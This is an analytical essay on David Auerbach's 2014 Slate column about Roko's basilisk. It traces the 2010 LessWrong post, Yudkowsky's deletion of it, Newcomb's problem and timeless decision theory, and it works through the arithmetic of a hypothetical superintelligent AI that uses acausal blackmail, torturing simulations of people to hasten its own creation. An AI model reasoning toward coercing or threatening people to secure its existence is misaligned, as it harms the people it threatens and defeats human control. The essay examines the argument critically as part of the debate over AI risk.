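# David Auerbach's 2014 Slate article on Roko's basilisk

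## The 2010 post and its deletion

On 17 July 2014 the online magazine Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", a column in which David Auerbach described Roko's basilisk for general readers. Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who foresaw it and did not do all they could to help create it. A user called Roko posted it in 2010 on the forum LessWrong, and the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post within hours. Much of the later quarrel over Auerbach's column is about what Roko argued and how Yudkowsky reacted.

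### LessWrong and its plans for AI

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The movement that grew up around it and related blogs is known as the rationalists. Members could publish on LessWrong without an editor's approval. They needed only a few points of "karma", the forum's running score for contributions that other users liked, as Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015).

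In 2010, Yudkowsky's research organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was called the Singularity Institute (SIAI). Its staff expected someone to eventually build an AI far more capable than any human, and believed it could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They wanted the first such AI to be a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent AI that reliably promotes what humans value.

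That left the problem of writing down what humans value. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He has since said the idea was obsolete as early as 2004, but LessWrong's members were still discussing it as a live plan in 2010, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki is a sceptics' wiki whose editors openly dislike LessWrong. They also preserved a copy of Roko's post and screen captures of the replies, so their article is indispensable for the documents' wording but needs more care as a guide to their meaning.

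### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

Roko's argument depends on an AI being able to influence people who lived before it. The idea that this might be possible comes from a puzzle the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A being that predicts human choices very reliably sets out two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The being has already made its prediction, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

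| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. The expected payoffs are then:

- opaque box only: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2*p* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, or when *p* exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

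Followers of causal decision theory, the standard view that you should choose the act with the best effects, still take both boxes, because the money is already in place and nothing you do now can move it. If the chance that the opaque box is full is *q*, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The disagreement is over whether the chance of finding the million may vary with your choice. In the first calculation it does, because your choice is good evidence of the forecast. Causal decision theorists let it vary only if your choice causes the box's contents, which it does not.

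The same reasoning gives an odd result in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The wiki article by LessWrong's members about the affair, also hosted on the Alignment Forum, gives an example. Each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. If the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. A causal decision theorist still defects, because defecting pays more against either move when that move is taken as fixed.

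Under Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory (TDT), you choose as if you were settling the output of every copy or prediction of your reasoning. You therefore cooperate with your copy. In Newcomb's problem you take one box, because a sufficiently accurate predictor must already have gone through reasoning very like yours and reached the same conclusion. TDT was unfinished when Roko used it. Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it leaves the formal statement of the algorithm for later.

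If a decision can be tied to a prediction made years before, both cooperation and threats across time seem possible. LessWrong's wiki article illustrates this with two agents, Alice, who exists now, and Bob, who does not exist yet. Alice has read the code that Bob will run. She knows that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she does not. If Bob is a causal reasoner, she can see that he will not bother to punish her, since her choice will already be in the past and punishment would use up resources. If he reasons by TDT, he may treat his decision and her forecast of it as one and the same, and then her knowledge of the code seems to be enough to make her pay. This is acausal blackmail, a threat meant to work only because the victim predicts it, with no message or causal contact between the parties. Stuart Armstrong had discussed the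 idea on LessWrong in March 2010, before Roko's post, drawing on a workshop where Yudkowsky had described it.

### Roko's argument

Roko was a prolific and respected contributor and, according to RationalWiki, an intern at the institute at the time. On 22 July 2010 he published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", about how a commitment to saving the world strains a person's private life. The next day he published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He wrote it for insiders, and an outsider would have found most of it unreadable.

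The passage that became famous starts from the good outcome, in which someone builds a superintelligent AI based on CEV and it ends up in charge of the world. More than 150,000 people die every day without such an AI, by RationalWiki's figure, so the AI would prefer to have been built sooner. It would also prefer that its creation had been more certain. Donations to work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, would have helped with both.

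By the time the AI can act, punishment can't change those donations, so a causal reasoner would not punish anyone. But donors in 2010 could try to predict what the AI would do, and they would give more if they expected it to punish people who gave too little. Roko wrote that an AI that reasoned acausally might therefore "have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income. People who had never thought about the problem would enjoy a world of plenty, while many existing donors, perhaps "the least generous half", would find it a living hell.

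Many of the donors the AI might punish would be dead before it existed. The usual answer on LessWrong was that the AI could simulate a dead donor and punish the simulation, and that an accurate simulation of you is you, so you have as much reason to fear for it as for yourself. Yudkowsky had defended this view of personal identity in earlier posts. A reader who rejects it has much less reason to fear the punishment.

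Roko added that anyone who took the possibility seriously and gave more to be safe would show that the threat works on people like them, which would give the AI more reason to target them. The people most exposed were those who had followed the argument to its end, since they came closest to having the AI's reasoning in their own heads. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an agent which counts only total welfare would accept it.

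Roko expected readers to object that nobody could take such a punishment seriously enough to act on it. He replied that one person at SIAI had been severely worried, "to the point of having terrible nightmares", and wished to remain anonymous. This is thin evidence, since it is a second-hand report of one unnamed person from an author who needed an example. But it indicates that the worry had reached somebody at the institute before the post went up. RationalWiki's editors go further and say that the staff were actively discussing something like the basilisk by that July.

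The post's title refers to Roko's proposed escape, which was to buy a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give all the winnings to the cause. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had championed on the forum, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. In some branch, then, a version of the buyer wins and donates a fortune, which fulfills the buyer's side of the bargain for the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

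Another commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for an AI of this kind. Roko asked why the probability should be so small, and added that a tiny chance could still matter with 10⁵⁰ future lives at stake. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁴¹ lives, enough to outweigh any ordinary consideration. LessWrong users were familiar with arguments of this form and with the suspicion that something is wrong with them.

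Roko meant the post as an argument against CEV, not an appeal for money. If an AI built to embody human values would torture many of the people who had worked hardest to create it, he argued, then its builders had chosen the wrong goal. In the comments, Gerard said that threats of torture were more likely to make a mob storm the institute's gates than to raise donations. "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," Roko replied, in the exchange that Bensinger quotes. He then proposed replacing CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives" on people who work to reduce existential risk. This redesign was meant to prevent the threat from arising, while the lottery ticket was for individuals already subject to it.

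### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, first quoting the sentence about the nightmares. He wrote that he did not usually talk like this but would make an exception, then continued, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capitals, he warned against thinking in sufficient detail about superintelligences that are considering whether to blackmail you, because only such thinking could give them a motive to go through with it.

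In the calmer middle of the comment, Yudkowsky argued that there was an "obvious equilibrium", a stable policy for everyone concerned, in which you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone known to ignore threats. But nobody had yet proved this within a finished version of TDT, and he thought people should obviously avoid the subject until somebody did. They could leave any worthwhile acausal bargains to a Friendly AI, which would probably also act to cancel the effects of real blackmail, so that no superintelligence had a reason to attempt it.

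He then said he was banning the post so that it would not give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against people foolish enough to think about them closely. He doubted that anyone so foolish knew enough detail for the danger to be real, and was not sure that he did himself. He wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with a dangerous thought, and he was disheartened that people could be that clever and still not keep quiet about it. In a closing parenthesis, he explained to bystanders who wondered about his use of capitals that Roko had just done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

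A reader could conclude from this either that Yudkowsky believed the threat was real or that he did not. He thought that the right policy defeats blackmail, and elsewhere in the same thread he observed that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite wishes. Yet he also treated the topic as hazardous to think about and shouted at the man who had raised it. He never wrote that CEV would lead to torture, but he did not deny it in this comment either. He later explained that he had acted out of caution, not belief, but people who read the comment in 2010 did not have that explanation.

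Within four hours Yudkowsky had removed the post and the whole discussion beneath it. In a notice, he wrote that the original version had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this alone would justify the shutdown, even if everything discussed there turned out to be false, "which is hopefully the case". He told members to drop the subject, said he would ban all further comments on it, and warned that with enough "time, effort, knowledge, and stupidity it is possible to hurt people". He did not say how many readers had been harmed or describe any case, though Roko's post had mentioned one.

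### The ban

The deletion also removed the counterarguments in the comments. RationalWiki's editors, who are not sympathetic to LessWrong, describe the deleted comments as full of good refutations and complain that the ban kept these from the people who were frightened. Moderators went on removing comments about the basilisk, sometimes without telling the writers. In December 2010, in a thread with the unrelated title *Best career models for doing research?*, one member reported that a comment touching on Roko's post had become visible only to its writer, who had asked in it to be told if it crossed a line. Another member called this "kinda creepy", and a third doubted that anybody had designed the software to work that way. In the same month, a user protested by threatening to raise existential risk slightly each time a moderator censored a post. The user planned to do this by emailing right-wing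 bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed, but Yudkowsky did not give way.

Roko had left the site after the rebuke and deleted everything he had posted there. He returned briefly under a new username for the December thread, where he wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas" or followed the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings by technology. He said he had come across tools with which he could do himself a great deal of harm through a moment's carelessness, and he put the probability involved at about 1 in 500.

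People often quote that passage as evidence of the basilisk's power. Roko does seem to have believed that he was at real risk, but he regretted much more than this one argument. In another comment in the thread, the writer, apparently Roko again, complains of having sunk five years into learning that most people are "irrational, hypocritical and selfish", that anyone who tries to help bears the whole burden and almost certainly fails, and that the future is "an impending train wreck". Another member told him that he sounded depressed.

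LessWrong members called the post "the Forbidden Post" for some months before the phrase "Roko's basilisk" first appeared, in a February 2011 comment by the user cousin_it. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford had given the word a modern sense in his 1988 science fiction story "BLIT". According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, a man named Robbo in the story paints an image on a wall as an act of terrorism, and the image kills anyone who looks at it by forcing the brain into thoughts it cannot think. Another LessWrong user, jimrandomh, had pointed out the likeness in a comment on Roko's original post. The comparison suited an argument that supposedly endangered people who understood it. Yudkowsky later described the argument as a potential information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

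About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky joined an uncensored discussion of the basilisk on Reddit. But LessWrong kept its ban until October 2015, when the site put up a wiki page on the subject and Bensinger told members they were free to link to it. Auerbach's column appeared fifteen months before the ban ended.

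## What Auerbach's article says and argues

David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk in Bitwise, Slate's technology column, where he was free to be opinionated and funny. He had been a software engineer at Microsoft, where he worked on its Messenger chat service, and then at Google, so he could follow a technical puzzle. According to *David B. Auerbach*, a profile by New America, the think tank that later made him a fellow, he wrote the column from 2013 to 2016 and earned a National Magazine Award nomination for covering the hearings on HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website.

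The article's subheading was "Why Are Techno-Futurists So Freaked Out by Roko's Basilisk?", according to the bibliography of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article on singularity thought experiments as implicit religion. The question assumes that they were freaked out, and most of the column is accordingly about the people who took the argument seriously. Auerbach spends little time on whether the argument is any good.

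### Monsters, minds and money

Auerbach's column on Roko's basilisk opens with a mock warning: "Reading this article may commit you to an eternity of suffering and torment." He then names three pieces of internet folklore: Slender Man, a faceless figure who stalks children; Smile Dog, a picture that torments whoever looks at it; and Goatse, an obscene photograph that people tricked one another into opening. He writes that the basilisk is more threatening than any of them. If you see it or think about it too hard, he says, you will spend eternity in its torture chamber, and if you die it will resurrect you and start again. He likens it to the cursed videotape that kills its viewers in the horror film *The Ring*.

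The comparison suits a general reader, since several of these stories also involve something that harms people who look at it. But it presents the argument as a ghost story before Auerbach has explained any of it. It also changes the meaning of the name, which on LessWrong referred to the argument itself. Auerbach introduces Roko's Basilisk, with a capital B, as "an evil, godlike form of artificial intelligence", and for most of the column he treats it as a character who sees, wants and threatens things.

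Auerbach describes Roko's post in one short paragraph, almost entirely in questions. He asks what would happen if a "somewhat malevolent AI" came about and punished people who did not do its bidding, and what would happen if it could punish people today for not helping it come into existence. He then asks whether, in that case, LessWrong's readers were being given a choice between helping the evil AI and suffering. The paragraph doesn't mention CEV, donations or the lottery ticket. Auerbach next quotes the angriest parts of Yudkowsky's reply, including the capitals, but leaves out the calmer middle about ignoring blackmail. He adds that, according to Yudkowsky, several LessWrong users had suffered nightmares because of Roko and reached "the point of breakdown". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post of July 2026, quotes this passage to show how much power rationalists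 ascribe to superintelligent AI.

Auerbach next explains the singularity, the hypothetical point when computing power becomes great enough for superhuman AI and for simulating and uploading human minds. He traces the term to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. He dates the conversation to 1958, but von Neumann died in 1957, and Ulam published his recollection of it in 1958. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the engineer Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea, and many who share their interest expect the singularity within about fifty years.

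Much of the column's social comedy is in this part. Auerbach describes Kurzweil as "chugging 150 vitamins a day" to live until the singularity. Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel are enthusiasts for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, which Auerbach calls "the perennial favorite of rich dudes who want to live forever". He quotes Yudkowsky calling anyone who doesn't sign up their children "a lousy parent". Earlier in the column, he names Thiel and Kurzweil as financial backers of MIRI.

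### Torment or service

Auerbach explains the fear using timeless decision theory and Newcomb's problem. In his version of the problem, a superintelligent alien offers the boxes and a supercomputer predicts the choice. He gives the case for taking both boxes, then the case for taking one, then wavers back again, and he admits that the problem has "baffled no end of decision theorists". He reports that his wife once said she would take one box because "I trust the computer."

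He then adds a harder version from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which the alien opens Box B before you choose and shows you that it is empty. Auerbach writes that under TDT you should still take only Box B, even though you will get nothing. He concedes that the reason is hard to summarise, but offers what he considers the simplest argument. To predict your choice, the computer would have to simulate the universe with you in it, and the simulated you could not tell that it was a simulation. You might therefore be the simulation. If you are, taking only Box B causes the alien to put $1 million in the real Box B, and the real you collects it.

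Auerbach applies this to the basilisk. You might now be in a simulation that the basilisk is running, he suggests, and it might be offering you two boxes of its own, which he shows in a diagram. Lucia (2017), in *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible*, a series on a website of strange stories, lists his column as a source and describes Box A as helping to create the AI and Box B as either nothing or eternal suffering. In Auerbach's text, the AI wants you to take both boxes and has put torment in Box B if you take only that one.

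| Your choice | What you do | What the AI puts in Box B if it forecasts this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | Devote your life to helping create the AI | Nothing |
| Box B only | Refuse to help | Eternal torment |

The usual advice is now reversed. Newcomb's predictor rewards people who take one box, while the basilisk punishes them. Box A has also changed from a free $1,000 into a lifetime of work. Auerbach gives no arithmetic for this version, but it runs parallel to the original. Let *c* be the cost of a life of service, *T* the harm of the torment, and *p* the probability that the AI forecasts your choice correctly. The expected results are then:

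- both boxes: −*c* − (1 − *p*)*T*
- Box B only: −*pT*

Serving is better when (2*p* − 1)*T* is greater than *c*. If the AI predicts correctly nine times in ten, the torment has to be more than 1.25 times as bad as the burden of serving. Eternal torment is so bad that serving is better whenever the AI's predictions are more accurate than a coin toss. A causal decision theorist would still refuse, because the contents of Box B are already fixed and refusing always avoids *c*.

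Unlike Newcomb's alien, which has no stake in what you choose, the basilisk set the terms to get your help. It therefore has a reason to offer the boxes only if it expects people to give in. Auerbach's answer to the question in his subheading depends on this point.

### Who is in danger

Auerbach holds that the basilisk threatens only people who already accept all of its premises. They must think that a superintelligent AI may come and that it could simulate them, follow TDT, and be willing to take what he calls "the two-box deal". He writes, "The problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you." At its strongest, this claim is about incentives as well as psychology. As in Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, threats are pointless against people who ignore them, so an AI that could predict people's responses would leave the unpersuaded alone.

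Auerbach finds it ironic that the only people whose mental health is at risk from the idea are those who have "already bought into Yudkowsky's thinking". Yudkowsky had accused Roko of endangering readers by describing it. Auerbach could describe it in Slate without doing the same because, on his account, almost none of the magazine's readers held the beliefs that would make it dangerous.

Auerbach also claims that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above". He gives no number and quotes no member who professed all of these beliefs. His evidence is Yudkowsky's outburst, the reported nightmares, and Roko's later regret at ever having met such ideas. This is good evidence that a few people were frightened, but weaker evidence of belief, because someone who thinks an argument is probably wrong can still lose sleep over it when the penalty is eternal torture. It would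 be safer to claim that some members took the premises seriously enough to be distressed, which is enough to explain why the subject was sensitive on LessWrong.

### Why Yudkowsky suppressed the idea

Auerbach writes that Yudkowsky censors mentions of the basilisk because he thinks that "the idea of the Basilisk (and the ideas behind it) is dangerous", not because he thinks the basilisk exists or will exist. A reader who stopped halfway through the column might think Auerbach was accusing Yudkowsky of believing in it. Near the start, Auerbach writes that Yudkowsky "reacted with horror", and that some influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe what the reader is about to learn, without saying how much of it they believe.

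Drawing on the two-box problem, Auerbach says the AI need not be likely for the idea to be dangerous. For a person committed to timeless decision theory (TDT), thinking about a bargain with such an AI "literally makes it more likely to happen", since an AI that saw the threat working would have a reason to make it. Someone who put the chance of any such AI at one in a million could still reasonably support a ban on discussing the idea, if they thought that spreading it raises that chance and that silence does very little harm.

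In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky warned about the topic but doubted that the danger was real, which supports this reading well. However, Auerbach blurs two kinds of harm. An idea can be dangerous because it gives readers nightmares or because it makes the blackmail more likely, and only the second requires decision theory. Yudkowsky had mentioned both. Auerbach reports the nightmares early on but explains the ban mainly by the blackmail, which is stranger and makes a better story.

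Auerbach calls the basilisk "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for the members who accept its premises. He says he was about to compare it to H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories when he found that Yudkowsky had already compared it to the *Necronomicon*, Lovecraft's fictional book of evil knowledge and demonic spells.

### What worried Auerbach

Auerbach says that the basilisk is harmless to almost everyone, but he sees "a more serious issue" in the great deal of prestige and money that Yudkowsky and other transhumanists were attracting, mostly from rich people in technology. He doubts that their projects, which "only seem to involve publishing papers and hosting conferences", will produce either the basilisk or a benevolent AI. He is troubled by the mixture of "messianic ambitions, being convinced of your own infallibility, and a lot of cash". He writes that this never works out well, whatever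 the ideology, and he does not expect Yudkowsky's circle to be an exception.

Auerbach also describes Yudkowsky as a utilitarian, for whom the greatest good of the greatest number is always justified "even if a few people have to die or suffer along the way". His example is Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let a sufficiently large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. The argument adds up the harms. If each speck does a tiny harm *s* and the torture does harm *H*, the specks do more harm in total once the number of people exceeds *H* divided by *s*. Auerbach concedes that Yudkowsky had "a lot of people" in mind and that nobody is likely to face the choice. He worries about people who "believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", and thinks they come to believe this through this sort of addition.

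The column's strongest argument would hold even if the basilisk were a complete misunderstanding. People who think they are saving the world can justify almost any harm to others, and if they are also sure of their reasoning, they have little reason to check it. A rule against harming individuals would restrain them, but a strict utilitarian will break the rule if doing so produces more good overall. Donors' money lets them act without first persuading the public. Auerbach doesn't contradict himself by predicting that MIRI will fail to build anything, because the harm he fears would come from the people and not from their AI.

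Auerbach's evidence is much weaker than his reasoning. He describes no case in which MIRI, Yudkowsky or a donor harmed somebody for the greater good. The charge of infallibility depends largely on the tone of one angry comment, and Auerbach leaves out the part where Yudkowsky says he is not sure he knows enough himself. He also gives no historical examples to support the generalisation "never works out well". It is a reasonable warning about a type of group, but Auerbach states it as a prediction about these particular people, and he needed to say much more about them to support it.

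### How the mockery works

Auerbach gives his subjects considerable credit. He calls Yudkowsky "a prominent contributor to academic discussions of technological ethics and decision theory", describes LessWrong's members as "highly analytical sorts", and treats Newcomb's problem as a real puzzle. But his religious language undoes much of this. He calls TDT "a critical article of faith", though it was an unfinished proposal in a field where experts disagree. He writes that the singularity brings "the machine equivalent of God itself" and that believers "bow down" to their machine overlord, and he calls Friendly AI "Eliezer's Big Friendly God", echoing Roald Dahl's children's book *The BFG*. Readers who have absorbed this vocabulary will take the word "messianic" as a plain description when they reach it.

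In the article's cruellest line, Auerbach writes that believing in the basilisk "may simply be a 'referendum on autism,' as a friend put it." He does not explain the phrase, but it seems to mean that people fall for the argument because they are autistic. He offers no evidence for this, and the line is as insulting to autistic people as to LessWrong. Crediting a friend lets him print the joke without quite asserting it, and in the next sentence he moves on to the serious issue.

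Auerbach ends by applying the argument to himself. He imagines that "a snarky Slate tech columnist" publicises an idea that destroys its readers' sanity, and so delays the arrival of Friendly AI. In utilitarian terms, the harm he does would far outweigh any good that might come from his life. He then imagines Yudkowsky, preserved by cryonics and merged with the singularity, simulating whether Auerbach will write the column. "Please, Almighty Eliezer, don't torture me," he begs. In this scenario, Yudkowsky has replaced the AI as the one who decides whom to punish.

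## Where LessWrong's defenders dispute the article

LessWrong's ban was still in force in July 2014, but moderators allowed some discussion of press coverage, and members opened a thread on Auerbach's article that month. In August 2014 Yudkowsky explained at length on Reddit why he had deleted Roko's post. Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, published his list of misconceptions in October 2015, as the ban ended. They all had a stake in LessWrong's reputation, and Yudkowsky was describing his own motives four years later, but they also knew the people and the jargon much better than Auerbach did.

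### How many people believed it

Auerbach wrote that "at least some" members believed every premise the threat requires. Bensinger complained that Auerbach "glosses over the question of how many Less Wrong users (if any)" believed in the basilisk, and said that other commenters had promptly rejected Roko's argument. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong writer quoted in Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, thought that only a few members took it very seriously. He also found it funny that outsiders who had never met a victim could explain so confidently who the victims were.

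In the July thread, one member guessed that fewer than ten people believed the argument, and that somewhat more avoided the subject just in case, because Yudkowsky had reacted so strongly. This member thought LessWrong was "unusually accommodating of people who worry about the basilisk" rather than unusually worried itself. Another member answered that outsiders could reasonably judge a community by its declared policies, and that LessWrong's was a ban.

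Some evidence supports Auerbach. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that distressed LessWrong readers emailed the site's editors for help, since hardly any other site would discuss the idea. The editor who started the RationalWiki article said in the July thread that these readers knew the idea was silly but worried anyway, and that the emails stopped once the article was up. The article also quotes Michael Anissimov, formerly MIRI's advocacy director, who said in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". Roko estimated the chance of harm at 1 in 500, which means he mostly disbelieved the threat, and his estimate doesn't show how many members agreed with him.

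The best numbers come from a 2016 survey of people who read LessWrong or the blogs around it.

| Is Roko's argument correct? | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

Of the 75 who gave a plain yes, about 36 also thought that arguments of this kind were dangerous for reasons of decision theory. These 36 come closest to the believers Auerbach had in mind, and they make up about 2.5 per cent of those who answered. That figure may be too high, because a few per cent of respondents will say yes to almost anything, and the survey's author regretted not having asked an absurd question as a control. Eight of the 75 also said elsewhere in the survey that they did not know what the argument was.

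Anxiety about the basilisk was more common than belief in it. Of 1,606 people, 331 had felt anxious about it at some point, though 189 of these said they worried about everything. On a separate question, 804 people said they had spent at least a few seconds worrying about it. For 711 of them the longest spell was an hour or less, and for 13 it was a month or more. The survey also tested the "referendum on autism" joke. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the chances much more.

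The respondents were self-selected and answered two years after the column. By then, only about a fifth of those who knew the argument had encountered it in Roko's post, so the figures can't settle what members believed in 2014. They fit a community with a few believers and a larger number of people whom the argument had once briefly made uneasy. Auerbach's "at least some" is true of such a community, but his subheading is not, because it describes techno-futurists in general as freaking out.

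### A benevolent AI, and an argument against building it

Auerbach calls the AI "somewhat malevolent" in one place and "evil" in another, but Roko's AI was the Friendly AI that LessWrong hoped for. Writers who disagree about the threat agree on this. RationalWiki's editors describe it as the AI we get "if everything goes right". In *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020), a blogger who finds the affair absurd calls it benevolent. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a writer who takes the threat seriously defines it as "approximately human-aligned".

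The mistake matters because Roko claimed that a good AI would torture people out of concern for the lives lost to delays in building it, whereas nobody needs an argument to show that an evil AI would be bad to build. Bensinger explains the misunderstanding by noting that someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may be arguing for Q, but may equally be arguing against P because Q is intolerable. Roko was arguing against building such an AI. Readers who missed this thought he was telling people to obey it, and some thought he was raising money.

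Auerbach never accuses Roko or MIRI of using the basilisk to raise money, although he discusses the threat and MIRI's donors in the same article. The 2016 survey gives little support to the suspicion that they did. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but their gifts came to $6,601, which was roughly five per cent of the total and about in proportion to their numbers.

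Yudkowsky himself helped separate the threat from the benevolent AI. On Reddit he wrote that no AI based on CEV would ever torture people in this way, that he had treated this part of the post as "a red herring", and that he had immediately thought of the whole class of similar threats. His 2010 comment is accordingly about superintelligences in general and the "extremely evil things" they might do. A journalist who worked mainly from that comment could easily conclude that the threat was an evil AI, as Auerbach described it. RationalWiki also quotes Yudkowsky's retort that if he expected some design to torture people, he "would just build a different AI instead", which is what Roko had proposed.

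### What the deletion showed

Yudkowsky conceded on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He said he had been shocked that someone could think he had found an idea that would get people tortured for knowing it, and then promptly post it on the public internet. It did not matter to him whether Roko was right. He thought the post resembled many other possible ideas, one of which might turn out to be harmful, and that none of them could do a reader any good, so even a remote risk was reason enough to delete it.

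This is coherent and fits the doubts Yudkowsky expressed in 2010, but it is milder than what he wrote then. One reason he gave for the ban was that discussion might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their blackmail. A member in the July thread pointed out that his explanations had varied and called a screen capture of the original comment "damning". Yudkowsky admitted he should have made clear that his yelling did not mean he thought Roko was right.

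Auerbach's reading is more consistent with Yudkowsky's later explanation than his critics allow. Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky thought the idea was dangerous but did not believe that the basilisk existed or would exist. A month later, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not decided the post was a real hazard, but "was afraid some unknown variant of it might" be one. The two accounts differ much more on how worried he was than on what worried him. Auerbach also could not have read this explanation before writing the article. In the earlier Reddit discussion, according to RationalWiki's editors, Yudkowsky kept telling opponents that their arguments were flawed while refusing to say why.

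Auerbach's claims about the victims are less well supported. He has Yudkowsky reporting that Roko gave several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko's post mentions one person with nightmares, a member of the institute's circle, and the post can't have caused them because they came before it. Yudkowsky quoted Roko's sentence about the nightmares and said he wanted to spare other people the same. His deletion notice claims psychological damage to "at least some readers", so the plural has a basis, but neither text mentions a breakdown.

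Yudkowsky's later moderation did not help his case. In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd made a joke about the basilisk, and members discussed it in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One member who had been removed from LessWrong's Facebook group complained that Yudkowsky had thrown out a number of people without warning, including several who had taken part in threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone he saw making stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were "a perfectly legitimate target" of the sweep. Another member of the group then asked what his own stupid comment had been. Others thought Yudkowsky had no right to complain about people learning the story from RationalWiki, because he had kept it off LessWrong for years. Still, the bans are little evidence of what he believed, since he would have banned much the same people whether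 he secretly feared the basilisk or was just sick of hearing about it.

### Whether the threat could work

Auerbach argued that a rational AI would go ahead with its blackmail if it saw that the blackmail was working. The defenders accept this but deny that the blackmail would work.

Punishment after the fact gains the AI nothing in itself, so it could profit only from a policy of punishment that people had foreseen. Let *r* be the rise in the chance that people help if the AI really has such a policy, *V* the value to it of being built earlier, and *C* the cost of carrying out the punishment. The policy pays only if:

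*r* × *V* > *C*

*V* could be enormous. Suppose the policy would bring the AI forward by one day, saving 150,000 lives, and the punishment would use resources that could otherwise save 15. The policy would then save more lives than it sacrificed if *r* were even slightly above 1 in 10,000. The defenders therefore have to show that *r* is practically zero, not just that few people would give in.

They have a good reason for thinking it is. *r* depends on how people respond to the AI's real policy, and nobody in 2010 could inspect the code of a machine that did not exist. A donor, however frightened, would give the same amount whether or not the AI was going to punish anyone, so *r* is zero. Yudkowsky made a related point on Reddit. An AI that benefited from people's fear would do best to leave them afraid and then not bother torturing them. To be sure that it wouldn't cheat like this, the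 victim would need very detailed knowledge of it. He said that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they were trying to arrange it. If Roko was right that the prospect of torture should put people off building the AI, *r* might even be negative.

A victim who did know enough could still refuse. In a later comment about threats in general, Yudkowsky illustrated this with the ultimatum game, in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to split a sum, here $10. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player can expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6, or $5, and gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. By the same rule, someone who thinks a blackmailer is owed nothing should never pay.

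However, this is a policy rather than a proven result. LessWrong's wiki article describes the problem of defining a blackmail-free equilibrium as unsolved, and says that nobody has formally shown that theories like TDT give in to blackmail either. Yudkowsky therefore went beyond the established mathematics when he said, in a statement quoted by RationalWiki's editors, that under his theories rational agents should "ignore blackmail threats". He also said on Reddit that he was withholding further obstacles to the basilisk in case his reasoning had a flaw, which gives nervous readers little reassurance. People are also not ideal agents, and someone who knows they would give in to a threat gets little comfort from hearing that a perfectly rational person wouldn't.

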